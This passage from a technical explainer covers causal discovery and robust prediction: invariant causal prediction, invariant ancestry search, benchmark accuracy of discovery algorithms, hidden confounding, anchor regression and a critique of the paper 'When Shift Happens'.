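With 15 features there are 32,768 sets to test. The analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because the method can select a false cause only if it wrongly rejects the true parent set. Testing them all can still be slow, so Peters and colleagues suggest first narrowing down the features with an ordinary prediction method.

In the simulations, ICP kept the rate of false inclusions within the chosen 5% in all 100 settings, while the rates for the other methods, including GES and LiNGAM, reached 40% or more. But ICP had the highest rate of finding the complete parent set in only 23 of the settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM.

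### Why ICP often returns few parents

If the environments don't change the distribution of the target, the empty set passes and ICP returns nothing. This happens in the comparison between Town A's seasons and whenever there is only one environment. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify every parent in a linear model if, for example, there is a separate intervention on each feature, but few hospitals or states differ in this way.

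An analyst with data from only one environment can create several by splitting the records on another variable, as long as the target doesn't affect that variable. Splitting patients by year of birth would preserve the guarantee, but splitting them by a symptom of the target disease, such as cough, would not. Even a valid split may be too uninformative for ICP to find any parents.

ICP can also return an empty set even when the environments differ greatly. Suppose smoking and asbestos exposure both vary between towns, and both cause disease only by damaging lung tissue, and a clinic measures that damage. The sets {smoking, asbestos} and {damage} are both invariant, but they share no feature, so the intersection that ICP returns is empty even though damage is a parent of disease.

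If smoking also affects the disease directly, then {smoking, asbestos} and {smoking, damage} are both invariant, and ICP returns smoking alone. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) describes the general rule that, with unlimited data, ICP finds a parent only if the environments act directly on it or on another cause of the target that it directly affects. Damage meets neither condition here, so ICP misses it.

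### A safe causal claim can be a poor predictor

Smoking is a true parent in the last example, so ICP's output contains no false parents. But an intersection of invariant sets need not be invariant, and smoking alone is not, because smokers in a town with a shipyard fall ill more often than smokers elsewhere.

Mogensen and colleagues' invariant ancestry search (IAS) returns the union of all minimally invariant sets, rather than an intersection of sets. A minimally invariant set is an invariant set that stops being invariant if any feature is removed. In the example, IAS returns smoking, asbestos and damage. If there are no hidden variables and the environments don't act on the target directly, this set is invariant and includes everything that ICP would return. It contains only direct or indirect causes of the target.

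A simple example shows the difference for prediction. Damage is the sum of smoking, asbestos exposure and a noise term, and severity is the sum of smoking, damage and a second noise term. In the training data, smoking, asbestos exposure and the two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1.

| Features used | Risk in training | After asbestos shifts by m |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking (the ICP result) | 3 | 3 + m² |
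| Smoking and asbestos | 2 | 2 |
| Smoking and damage (the true parents) | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking, asbestos and damage (the IAS result) | 1 | 1 |

The ICP result is the least accurate of these predictors and the only one that an asbestos shift harms.

IAS returns a larger set than ICP but has a weaker guarantee. When a test wrongly accepts a set that is not invariant, ICP's intersection can only shrink, whereas IAS may add that set's features to its result, including effects of the target. Its guarantee therefore holds only for large samples and requires tests that reliably reject sets that aren't invariant. Mogensen and colleagues therefore test the empty set at a much stricter significance level, such as one in a million, and return nothing unless the environments clearly affect the target. In their simulations with 100 observations, IAS usually returned nothing.

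Mogensen and colleagues compared ICP and IAS on measurements of gene activity in yeast, which included 1,479 strains with one deleted gene each. A predicted pair counted as correct if deleting the first gene pushed the second gene's activity into the outer 1% tails of its normal range. ICP predicted eight pairs, of which six were correct, and IAS predicted 23, of which seven were correct. They note that this criterion may be too strict for indirect causes.

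Like ICP in the earlier example from Kostin and colleagues, IAS can miss a cause that did not vary during training, and its predictions then get worse when that cause shifts.

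## How accurate discovery algorithms are where the causes are known

In the yeast study, gene deletions showed which predicted causes were right. Most datasets have no such check, so researchers measure the accuracy of discovery algorithms on simulated data, where they chose the graph, or on physical, biological and technical systems whose structure is at least partly known.

### From arrows to parents

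Researchers score discovery algorithms by precision, recall and F1, as they do the graphs that language models write. The formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the reported graph into the true one, so lower is better.

Each arrow in a reported graph marks one variable as a parent of another. The graph's precision is the share of reported parents that are true parents, and its recall is the share of true parents that the algorithm finds. The benchmarks below give these scores for whole graphs, so variables with many parents count for more, and the score for any one target may be much better or worse.

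Suppose smoking and asbestos cause a disease and the disease causes cough, but an algorithm reports only smoking → disease and cough → disease. One of the two reported arrows is correct, so precision is 50%. The algorithm found one of the three true arrows, so recall is 33%, and F1 is 0.4. For the disease's causes alone, precision and recall are both 50%, because one of the two reported causes is correct and one of the two true causes was found. The SHD is 2, one for the missing asbestos arrow and one for the reversed cough arrow.

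SHD measures errors in parent sets poorly. A reversed arrow counts as one error, but it adds an effect to one variable's parent set and removes a cause from another's. SHD also favours algorithms that report few edges. An empty graph would have an SHD of 3 here, only one more than the algorithm's.

### Why simulated data flatter algorithms

In many simulations, variance increases along the causal order. In the linear model used earlier, smoking has variance 1, severity is smoking plus noise and has variance 2, and cough is severity plus noise and has variance 3. Sorting by variance gives the correct order, and regressing each variable on the earlier ones then gives the parents. PC could not find these directions with any number of patients.

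Sorting the variables by variance works here only because the simulation gives every noise term the same variance and does not rescale the variables. If the clinic divided its cough scores by ten, their variance would be 0.03 and cough would come first. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, recount that Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that variance also tends to increase along the causal order in common benchmarks, a pattern called varsortability. NOTEARS, a well-known algorithm that searches for a graph by continuous optimisation, implicitly exploited this pattern, which could explain why it recovered causal directions that its theory did not guarantee.

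Rescaling every variable to variance 1 removes the pattern but can leave a related one, in which the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain tends to rise along the causal order. This second pattern is less reliable in small graphs. In the three-variable model, the shares are 50% for smoking, 75% for severity and 67% for cough, so sorting by them would put cough before severity.

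Random graphs may also make directions easier to find than they are in practice. Benchmarks often draw arrows at random between pairs of variables, which tends to produce graphs with very few Markov equivalent alternatives. Kugler and colleagues simulated such graphs with 50 variables and non-normal noise. They compared DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM whose assumptions held in these data, with FLOP, a score-based method that can identify only the equivalence class. FLOP was more accurate, even with a graph picked at random from its class. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains without colliders, where each class contained 50 graphs, because FLOP found the right links but the directions were picked at random.

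Kugler and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a neutral benchmark. For example, one method of removing varsortability limits the strength of the effects, which brings the simulated data closer to violating faithfulness. They also cite evidence that some real data may be sortable, in which case an algorithm could legitimately use the pattern. They want researchers to treat each choice in a simulation as an assumption about the world, vary it gradually, and report where a method fails.

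### Seventeen methods and a random control

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 discovery methods and a random control on 1,200 simulated systems. In 1,000 of these, the variables have no meaning. Another 100 simulate operational processes in fields such as healthcare delivery and manufacturing, and the last 100 follow scientific formulas. In one operational scenario, wildfire smoke enters a home. Filters and behaviour affect how much smoke people inhale, which in turn affects their respiratory symptoms. The graph has 20 variables and 26 arrows, with separate variables for the true indoor pollution and the reading of a consumer sensor.

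Seven of the methods are pretrained neural networks, sometimes called foundation models. Developers train each network once on many datasets with known graphs, mostly simulated, and it then produces a graph directly from a new dataset. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes one such model, trained on simulated datasets with 2 to 50 variables and 100 to 599 rows.

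The control method puts the variables in a random order and regresses each on the earlier ones. On average, a random order puts the cause before the effect for half of the true arrows, so even this method finds some parents. The table shows selected results for the 100 operational systems, with 1,000 rows of data and no interventions.

| Method | Reported parents that are true | True parents found | F1 |
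|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 68% | 61% | 0.63 |
| GIES (a relative of GES) | 54% | 57% | 0.55 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 42% | 48% | 0.43 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 50% | 38% | 0.42 |
| PC | 43% | 27% | 0.33 |
| Random order | 20% | 38% | 0.25 |
| LiNGAM | 40% | 14% | 0.20 |
| NOTEARS | 36% | 14% | 0.20 |

LiNGAM and NOTEARS have a lower F1 than the random control. The parents they report are correct about twice as often as the control's, but they miss 86% of the true parents. The control also shows the weakness of SHD. Its average SHD was 93, while an empty graph would have scored between 25 and 67, which is better, because its SHD equals the number of arrows in the true graph.

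On data without interventions, FoundCause also had the highest F1 on the other two groups of systems, with 0.62 on the systems without meaning and 0.52 on those that follow formulas. Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained model can score well because the test simulations resemble the ones it was trained on. When they tested the pretrained methods on kinds of graph and mechanism outside the methods' documented training data, the methods' relative lead shrank only modestly, though this test still used simulated data.

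### Proteins, light and web services

FoundCause lost its lead on the 13 real datasets with published graphs that Li and colleagues assembled, which included measurements of abalone, cars and ozone. Without interventional rows, the average F1 was 0.39 for CDFM, 0.34 for TabCausal and 0.21 for FoundCause. Each method's scores varied widely between datasets, so a few datasets strongly affected the averages. Li and colleagues also developed TabCausal, but their benchmark hardly favours it, since FoundCause scored higher than TabCausal on all three groups of simulated systems.

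Blöbaum and colleagues report a much better result for their own model, an average F1 of 0.53 on 14 datasets. Eight of these are simulations, including versions of the Asia and Child graphs. The six real ones are two sets of protein measurements, one set from a light tunnel and three from a web shop's software. This average and the earlier one therefore cover different mixtures of data. GRaSP, a search algorithm that needs no pretraining, scored 0.52 on the same 14 datasets.

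The trivial baseline in that comparison links any two variables whose correlation is stronger than 0.3, and its F1 was 0.30. It gives no directions, so each link counts as two opposite arrows, at most one of which can be right. Two versions of LiNGAM scored 0.30 and 0.33, and NOTEARS scored 0.31, so on average these methods recovered arrows hardly better than the baseline.

Direction matters more for prediction than these averages suggest, because it separates causes from effects. When Blöbaum and colleagues ignored direction and scored only the links, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.71. FoundCause gives every link a single direction, so the ratio of these scores implies that roughly a quarter of the correctly found links pointed the wrong way. Each reversal puts an effect into a parent set. FoundCause made errors at a similar rate in a separate test on 102 real pairs of variables, choosing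 the right cause in 76.5% of them. Its accuracy fell to 68.4% when related pairs were given less weight. DirectLiNGAM was right for 49% of the pairs, no better than chance.

The protein data come from Karen Sachs and colleagues, who in 2005 measured 11 signalling molecules in individual immune cells. The dataset is attractive because it includes experiments that act on particular molecules. Blöbaum and colleagues score results on it against a consensus graph with 17 arrows. Li and colleagues caution that the published graphs for their real datasets, including this one, come from expert opinion or experimental evidence, and that nobody has independently verified them as the unique true graphs. If two of the 17 arrows were wrong and two real ones were missing, an algorithm that found the true graph would have an F1 of only 0.88.

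The way researchers use the protein data can also introduce errors. One of the two versions in the FoundCause comparison pools all 7,466 cells from the different experiments and treats them as ordinary observations. If an experiment changes two molecules at once, the experimental condition acts as a hidden common cause, so the molecules become correlated in the pooled data even when neither affects the other. Blöbaum and colleagues include this pattern in their training simulations, but some algorithms, such as PC, assume there are no hidden common causes.

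The light tunnel discussed earlier is one of the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices built for testing causal methods. Blöbaum and colleagues use a version with 10,000 measurements of 20 variables, taken with the controls set at random. Its 39 reference arrows follow from known physics, such as the effect of the light source on the sensors. Known physics is stronger evidence than expert consensus, but the earlier tests on the tunnel suggest that an arrow's absence is less certain than its presence.

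The web shop has a reference graph because engineers know which service calls which. A slow service delays the services that call it, so the arrows run from the called service to its caller. But delays also spread through queues and repeated requests, and many services slow down together, which makes direct effects hard to distinguish from indirect ones.

### Company decisions and company accounts

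In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) measured the conditions for discovery in financial data before testing the algorithms. They followed 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters and recorded 71 types of company action, such as personnel changes, from the companies' filings with the securities regulator. The possible effects were 11 items in the companies' accounts, such as revenue, equity and net income.

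Three annotators, who did not see the data, judged whether each action directly affects each item through an accounting mechanism. They labelled 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct, and the study left out another 130 as uncertain. The annotators were unanimous on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, so the reference graph contains expert error of the kind discussed earlier.

The researchers then measured one property of the data at a time.

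| Property | What they found | Why it matters for discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | After trimming, the top 1% of rows still made up 27% to 76% of each item's sum of squares | A few hundred rows can determine a fitted effect |
| Persistence | Five of the 11 items were hard to distinguish from random walks | Repeated quarters add much less information than independent observations |
| Overlap between items | The other ten items explained up to 83% of an item's variance | Little variation remains when a test holds the others fixed |
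| Rare actions | 40 of the 71 actions were too rare for a reliable test of a small effect | Real parents look independent of the target |
| Actions taken together | For the median action, another action occurred in the same company and quarter 89% of the time | The data can't easily separate their effects |

To measure how rarity affects detection, they added artificial effects of 0.1 standard deviations to the real data. A simple test detected the effect in 47% of attempts when the action occurred 200 times, and detecting it in 80% of attempts required about 752 occurrences. Of the 222 direct pairs, 132 involved actions that occurred less often than that.

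Accuracy here is measured by the AUROC, the probability that the algorithm scores a direct pair higher than a pair that is not direct. Guessing gives 0.5. The main version compares items that might be affected by the same action, so common actions gain no advantage. But some items, such as other comprehensive income, are rarely direct effects of anything. Scoring each pair by how often the annotators had labelled the same item as direct for other actions gave an AUROC of 0.860 without using any financial data.

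The researchers therefore added two stricter measures. For the first, they moved every action at least five quarters away from its real date, reran the method, and reported how much better it did with the real dates. For the second, they ranked each action's score against the other actions' scores for the same item, so that general knowledge about the item didn't help. The second measure is the closest to choosing a parent set for one target.

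| Method | AUROC within each action | Gain over shifted dates | AUROC after ranking within each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| Average change after an action | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |
| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ (a relative of PC for time series) | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Linear Granger test | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
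| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD (neural Granger model) | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

Cross-correlation measures how strongly an action correlates with later values of an item, averaged over companies. It does not try to separate direct from indirect effects, yet no discovery algorithm beat it on any of the three measures. The Granger tests, which check whether past actions help predict an item, did no better. In the last column, the uncertainty intervals for cross-correlation and the linear Granger test overlap, so the difference there is less certain.

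These figures are optimistic for all the methods, because the researchers used the expert labels to choose each method's best settings. However, PCMCI+ was so slow on this much data that it could hold at most two variables fixed at a time, so the researchers present its result as what a feasible version can recover.

Better choices of what to hold fixed might not have helped much. An action that isn't a parent of revenue should become independent of it once all of revenue's parents are held fixed. Jonnalagedda and colleagues tested this for revenue and the other items that measure a flow over the quarter, holding fixed each item's parents in the expert graph, including the uncertain ones. The AUROC within each action fell from 0.647 to 0.533. Estimates of true effects shrank by about half, mainly because companies took several actions in the same quarter. Across four ways of preparing the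 data, 64% to 83% of the detectable associations remained between actions and the items they supposedly don't affect.

The surviving associations could come from parents that the experts missed or from hidden common causes. A confounder that explained 1% of the remaining variance in both the action and the item would be enough to account for the typical association. The study can't show how much of the problem comes from the expert graph and how much from the data. It covers only companies that reported in every quarter, and a language model extracted the actions from their filings. But an analyst predicting revenue from such a panel would face the same difficulties, usually without an expert graph to reveal them.

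### When accuracy improves

More rows of data improve accuracy up to a point. In simulated systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Most of the other methods also gained little beyond 2,000 rows. As the number of variables increased from 10 to 100, PC's F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.20, while GIES's stayed close to 0.48.

Interventional data improves some methods and not others. When Li and colleagues replaced 200 of 1,000 ordinary rows with interventional ones, F1 on the formula-based systems rose from 0.47 to 0.53 for TabCausal and from 0.47 to 0.52 for GIES. It fell from 0.21 to 0.16 for IGSP, another method designed to use interventions. IGSP did especially badly when an intervention changed several variables at once. On the seven real datasets with interventions, TabCausal reached an average F1 of 0.46, the best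 result in Li and colleagues' tests on real data.

Matching the method to the data also helps, if the analyst knows enough to do it. In simulations by Kugler and colleagues, DirectLiNGAM failed as the noise approached a normal distribution and FLOP became much less accurate as the graphs grew denser, but neither had the other's weakness. Outliers harmed almost every method in CausalArena. On the simulated systems without meaning, F1 dropped from 0.66 in the baseline systems to 0.51 with outliers for FoundCause, from 0.51 to 0.36 for GIES, and from 0.26 to 0.06 for LiNGAM.

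### How many reported parents are wrong

The error rate depends mainly on the kind of data. For simulated operational systems with around 20 variables and 1,000 rows of data, 32% and 46% of the parents identified by the two best methods were false, and these methods missed 39% and 43% of the true parents. Most other methods missed well over half of the true parents.

For real datasets with published graphs, an average F1 gives only a rough estimate of the error rates. If false and missed parents are equally common, an F1 of 0.39 means that about 61% of the reported parents are false and 61% of the true ones are missing. With interventional data, the best average F1 was 0.46, which puts both error rates at about 54%. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference graphs. Invariant causal prediction had a smaller share of false causes in the yeast study, but it found few causes.

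The AUROC can't be converted into an error rate for panels like the financial one, where actions are rare and outcomes persist. The algorithms ranked parents no better than simple correlation did, so an analyst has little reason to treat their output on such panels as a list of causes.

Even at the best rates, few parent sets would be entirely correct. If FoundCause made independent errors at its rates for the operational systems, it would find both parents of a target with two true parents about 37% of the time and add 0.6 false ones on average. It would identify the exact parent set for about one such target in five.

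## Hidden common causes of the features and the target

Even an analyst with the exact parent set can end up with a misleading predictor. In the earlier example of unrecorded poverty, which leads people both to smoke and to breathe bad air at home, suppose smoking is the only recorded cause of the disease and the analyst correctly lists it as a parent. In a linear version,

X = U + v

Y = X + U + e

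where X is smoking, U is poverty, Y is the severity of the disease and v collects the other influences on smoking. U, v and e are independent, with mean zero and variance 1.

The covariance of X and Y is 3 and the variance of X is 2, so a regression on unlimited data gives smoking a slope of 1.5 and has a risk of 1.5. The true effect of smoking is 1, and a predictor with this causal slope has a risk of 2. The regression does better in training because it uses smoking as a sign of poverty.

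### The safest slope depends on what shifts

If the prediction is bX, its error is

Y − bX = (2 − b)U + (1 − b)v + e

A shift in v therefore does no harm when b is 1, and a shift in U does no harm when b is 2.

| Slope | Risk in training | A law sets everyone's smoking to a | A price change moves everyone's smoking by s | A recession raises poverty by m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 + m² |
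| 1.5 (regression) | 1.5 | 2 + 0.25a² | 1.5 + 0.25s² | 1.5 + 0.25m² |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + a² | 2 + s² | 2 |

The causal slope is the worst of the three in a recession. An increase of m in poverty raises smoking by m but severity by 2m, half of it through smoking and half through bad air. The causal slope counts only the effect of smoking, so it misses half of the increase. A different slope can help here, unlike in the asbestos example, because smoking changes with the hidden cause and so carries information about the shift.

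If the variables are normally distributed, you can't tell from the training data which slope is causal. A model without poverty, in which Y = 1.5X plus independent noise of variance 1.5, produces the same joint distribution of smoking and severity. Christiansen and colleagues give the linear, normal setting with a single feature as an example where the causal function can't be identified in general. It can become identifiable if the noise isn't normal, or if the data include an exogenous variable that affects smoking.

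### When the causal function is not minimax

The law and the price change both affect smoking, but only the law removes the link between smoking and poverty. After the price change, poorer people still smoke more than others. Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention confounding-preserving, and show that if every possible intervention preserves confounding, the causal function generally doesn't have the lowest worst-case risk. For example, if a price change can move smoking by at most 2 in either direction, a slope of 7/6 has a worst-case risk of 1.83, compared with 2 for the causal slope.

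The advantage shrinks as the interventions get stronger. In linear models, the causal function becomes the only minimax solution once interventions can vary the features without limit in every direction. More generally, Christiansen and colleagues show that if a predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's, the mean squared difference between their predictions can't exceed four times the variance of everything else that affects the target. That variance is 2 here, so the bound is 8. If interventions can raise the mean square of smoking to 200, no slope that differs from the causal slope of 1 by more than 0.2 can match its worst-case risk.

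Some interventions rule out a guarantee based on training data. If a future policy makes smoking depend on poverty in a new way, the policy's effect depends on the scale of the hidden variable, poverty, which the training data don't show. For every slope other than the causal one, there is a model that fits the training data equally well but in which that slope does arbitrarily worse than the best slope.

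As in the asbestos example, these results don't cover a shift in the hidden variable itself, such as a recession that makes more people poor.

### What invariant causal prediction returns

Hidden confounding also affects ICP, which returns the features common to all invariant sets. Suppose the towns differ only in tobacco advertising, A, which the analyst records. Advertising affects smoking, so X = A + U + v, and it affects the disease only through smoking.

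With unlimited data, the empty set fails because severity is higher where there is more advertising. Smoking alone also fails, because in a town with heavy advertising, a person who smokes a given amount is less likely to be poor and so tends to be less ill. Advertising alone passes, and so do advertising and smoking together. Advertising is the only feature in both passing sets, so ICP returns advertising, an indirect cause, and leaves out smoking, the only recorded parent.

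Peters and colleagues state that ICP usually still returns direct or indirect causes of the target when there are hidden variables. If any set of recorded features makes the target independent of the environment, the set of all the target's recorded direct and indirect causes does too. ICP keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes its test, so its output can't include an effect of the target unless a set passes by coincidence, because two influences cancel or the test has too little data.

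The result is a poor basis for prediction. Using advertising alone gives a risk of 6, while the predictor that uses both features, 1.5X − 0.5A, has a risk of 1.5 however advertising changes. The negative coefficient corrects for the part of smoking explained by advertising rather than poverty, and doesn't mean that advertising prevents disease.

If the towns differ in average poverty instead, no set passes. ICP then returns no features, although smoking is a parent.

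### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, uses a variable such as advertising without testing for invariance. An anchor is a recorded variable that affects the system from outside, and that neither the features, the target nor the hidden variables affect. Let R = Y − bX be the prediction error. Split it into R₁, the part that a linear regression on the anchors predicts, and R₂, the rest. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

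E[R₂²] + γE[R₁²]

The analyst sets the penalty γ. With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. As γ increases, it more heavily penalizes errors that vary with the anchor. In the limit, the error must be uncorrelated with the anchor, which is the condition the instrumental-variable method imposes. That method estimates the effect of smoking on severity by dividing advertising's effect on severity by its effect on smoking. It gives the causal slope only if advertising affects the disease through smoking alone and is unrelated to poverty.

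For linear models, the anchor regression objective equals the worst-case risk over shifts that enter the system in the same way as the anchor and are up to √γ times as strong as in training. Christiansen and colleagues likewise describe anchor regression as optimal for prediction under a set of bounded interventions.

The table gives the slopes for two possible anchors, each with variance 1. Advertising adds to smoking, while factory closures add to poverty.

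| γ | Slope with advertising as the anchor | Slope with factory closures as the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| No limit (instrumental variables) | 1 | 2 |

With advertising as the anchor and γ = 8, the predictor is protected against changes in advertising of up to about 2.8 standard deviations. Its worst-case risk over this range is 1.9, compared with 2 for the causal slope and 2.44 for least squares. Its training risk is 1.83, slightly higher than 1.67 for least squares. It does worse than the causal slope only when advertising changes by more than about 4.2 standard deviations.

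Factory closures are not a valid instrument, because they also affect the disease through bad air. The slope of 2 in the limit is therefore not the effect of smoking, but it still protects fully against closures. So the analyst can get this protection without knowing the full graph, or even whether the anchor acts on the feature or on the confounder.

But the analyst has to anticipate which kind of shift will come. With advertising as the anchor, the slope of 1.1 adds 0.81m² to the risk in a recession, whereas least squares adds only 0.44m². If the clinic records the anchor with noise, the anchor also gives less protection than the value of γ implies.

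### An explanation for why extra features help

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, use hidden confounding to explain two results from real prediction tasks. The first is that ordinary training often does as well as methods designed for shifts between environments. The second, from a study of sixteen tasks, is that models that used every feature did better than models that used only the causal ones. The paper's causal graph is like the one in the poverty example, and its environments differ in the distribution of the confounder. A shift in that distribution can change the features, the target and the relation between them at once.

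One simulation reproduces Simpson's paradox, where a relation in pooled data reverses within each group. The target rises with X inside every environment, but the average value of the hidden variable U differs greatly between environments. A regression on X alone fits a falling line, and three methods designed for distribution shifts behave similarly. When the model also receives summaries of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, it recovers the rising line. Adding a feature that carries information about U improves the predictions further, and a model given U predicts best.

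In general, the summaries recover the relation between X and the target within an environment, which need not be the causal effect, although Reddy and colleagues say that the summaries recover the correct relationship. For example, suppose Y = X − 1.5U + e, and the average of U varies between towns with a variance of 6. The pooled slope is −0.31. Adding each town's mean of X changes it to 0.25, which has the right sign but is only a quarter of the true effect of 1.

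For prediction, the slope within an environment can be more useful than the causal effect. In the poverty model, the best predictor that also uses a town's average smoking is 1.5X plus half that average, and its risk stays at 1.5 however poverty shifts. But this holds only if poverty causes any change in the average. If a price change moves smoking by s instead, the risk rises to 1.5 + s², which is higher than the plain regression's.

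### Splitting up predictive information

The theory in *When Shift Happens* uses mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and is zero when they are independent. A vertical bar means "when this is already known". Let F be the features as the model represents them, E the environment and Ŷ the prediction. Then the predictive information, I(Y; Ŷ), equals

I(F; Y | E) − I(F; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Y; E) + I(F; E) − I(Y; E | F) − I(F; E | Y)]

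| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| I(F; Y \| E) | Conditional informativeness | What the features reveal about the target within an environment |
| I(F; Y \| Ŷ) | Residual | Information about the target that the prediction fails to use |
| I(Y; E) | Label shift | How the target differs between environments |
| I(F; E) | Feature shift | How the features differ between environments |
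| I(Y; E \| F) | Concept shift | How the target differs between environments when the features are the same |
| I(F; E \| Y) | Variation | How the features differ between environments when the target is the same |

The formula holds for any causal graph in which the prediction depends only on the features. It follows from writing I(F; Y) in two ways,

I(F; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | F)

I(F; Y | E) + I(F; E) − I(F; E | Y)

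and averaging them. Reddy and colleagues point out that many methods work on a single term. Some remove information about the environment from the features, for instance, which lowers feature shift and can therefore lower predictive information too.

Their main theorem states that the bracket is zero if a hidden confounder affects both the features and the target, and the features are either all causes or all effects of the target. Only conditional informativeness and the residual would then matter. They conclude that a model should learn a separate relation for each environment. They say this supports the approach in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025), which trains a separate expert for each value of the confounder.

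The proof has a gap. When the features cause the target, it assumes that variation is at least as large as feature shift, and that label shift is at least as large as concept shift. But the two ways of writing I(F; Y) imply that label shift minus concept shift equals feature shift minus variation. The first assumption makes this difference zero or negative, and the second makes it zero or positive, so both can hold only if the difference is zero.

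The theorem does not hold in the poverty model. Suppose average poverty has a variance of 6 across many towns and all the variables are normally distributed. Smoking then carries 1 bit of information about severity within a town and 2 bits across all towns, whereas the theorem would give 1 bit for both. Feature shift is 1 bit and variation is zero, because among equally ill people, smoking no longer depends on the town. The proof uses the fact that holding the target fixed opens another path between the features and the environment. But severity also carries information about poverty, so holding it fixed can still reduce the total dependence. In the paper's simulations with proxies, variation likewise stayed at zero while feature shift increased.

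The advice to keep information about the environment may still hold despite this problem, since a model that removed that information here would lose the extra bit. But predictive information is a poor measure of accuracy in a new environment. As Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, a yes-or-no classifier that is always wrong has the maximum predictive information.

### Eight tabular datasets

Reddy and colleagues estimated the four kinds of shift on eight public datasets, including hospital readmission, food stamps and income. All four differed significantly from zero on every dataset, which the researchers take as a sign of hidden confounding.

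The estimates of concept shift can't be right. For readmission, concept shift was 2.032 and feature shift 0.097, a total of 2.129. Label shift and variation should add up to the same total, but they added up to 0.175. Readmission is a yes-or-no outcome, which can't hold more than 1 bit of information. On seven of the eight datasets, estimated concept shift was between 1.88 and 2.13. The significance tests don't detect this error because they measure how much the estimates vary between random subsets of the data, and every subset can have the same bias.

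They also trained five methods, first on the features that an earlier study classified as causal, then with the arguably causal features added, and finally on all the features. They trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and a standard neural network in the ordinary way. Group DRO minimises the risk in the worst training environment. IRM learns features for which the same classifier is best in every environment, and VREx penalises differences in risk between environments. The table shows average accuracy in new environments.

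| Method | Causal features | Plus arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For every method except IRM, nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features, many of which may be true parents. Adding the remaining features lowered accuracy for three of the five methods and raised it by only 0.3 points for XGBoost. These results only weakly support the claim that non-causal features help.

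Reddy and colleagues also report that methods with higher conditional informativeness minus the residual were more accurate. The formula predicts this whenever the bracket is small, with or without confounding. The bracket has to be small if the environments are similar. For readmission, it can add at most 0.07 bits, because it can't exceed the label shift.

Another measure, sign consistency, is meant to show how reliably each term improves along with accuracy, but its formal definition counts only how often the term moves in the favourable direction when the feature set grows. Conditional informativeness tends to rise with more features anyway. IRM had the second-highest sign consistency for this term, 0.78, but the second-lowest accuracy with all features.

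The methods designed for shifts may also have had low accuracy simply because these results average over random settings of each method. After tuning on five datasets, the neural network reached 80.9% in new environments and Group DRO 79.6%, with most of the gap coming from readmission. IRM averaged 65.5%, but its accuracy on the diabetes data had a standard deviation of 32 points across random seeds, which suggests unstable training more than a fault in the idea of invariance.

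The paper appeared at ICLR 2026. The conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, repeat the accuracies from 2025 and the theorem with the same two assumptions. A summary of the conference paper on the website Paper Notes, which appears to be machine-written, gives lower XGBoost accuracies of 64.35%, 72.80% and 72.90% for the three feature sets. If these are the revised figures, going from the arguably causal features to all features adds only 0.1 percentage points.

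### Features that stand in for the confounder

The paper's argument about proxies is easier to support. In the poverty model, suppose the clinic also records rent arrears, W = U + w, where w is independent noise of variance 1. Arrears neither cause the disease nor result from it, but they are correlated with poverty. The best fit is then (4X + W)/3.

| Predictor | Risk in training | Smoking set to a | Poverty shifts by m |
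|---|---|---|---|
| Causal slope | 2 | 2 | 2 + m² |
| Smoking | 1.5 | 2 + 0.25a² | 1.5 + 0.25m² |
| Smoking and arrears | 1.33 | 1.56 + 0.11a² | 1.33 + 0.11m² |

Adding arrears lowers the risk in every column compared with the regression on smoking alone, but the causal slope is still safer if a law moves smoking by more than 2. Using arrears also adds a new source of error, because a change in how landlords report them would shift the predictions without any change in the disease.

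Reddy and colleagues claim more generally that informative features of this kind always increase conditional informativeness and reduce concept shift. The increase follows from their definition of an informative feature. Their argument for the reduction again relies on which paths are open, but that doesn't determine how large a dependence is. In the poverty model with varied towns, including arrears does reduce concept shift, from 0.16 to 0.07 bits. Adding more proxies also reduced both concept shift and prediction error in Reddy and colleagues' simulations.

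*When Shift Happens* described the helpful features as proxies for hidden confounders in its 2025 abstract, but calls them "non-causal but informative covariates" in the abstract of its later conference version. The newer wording is a weaker claim, since a feature can improve predictions without containing any information about a confounder.

### Whether the data show confounding

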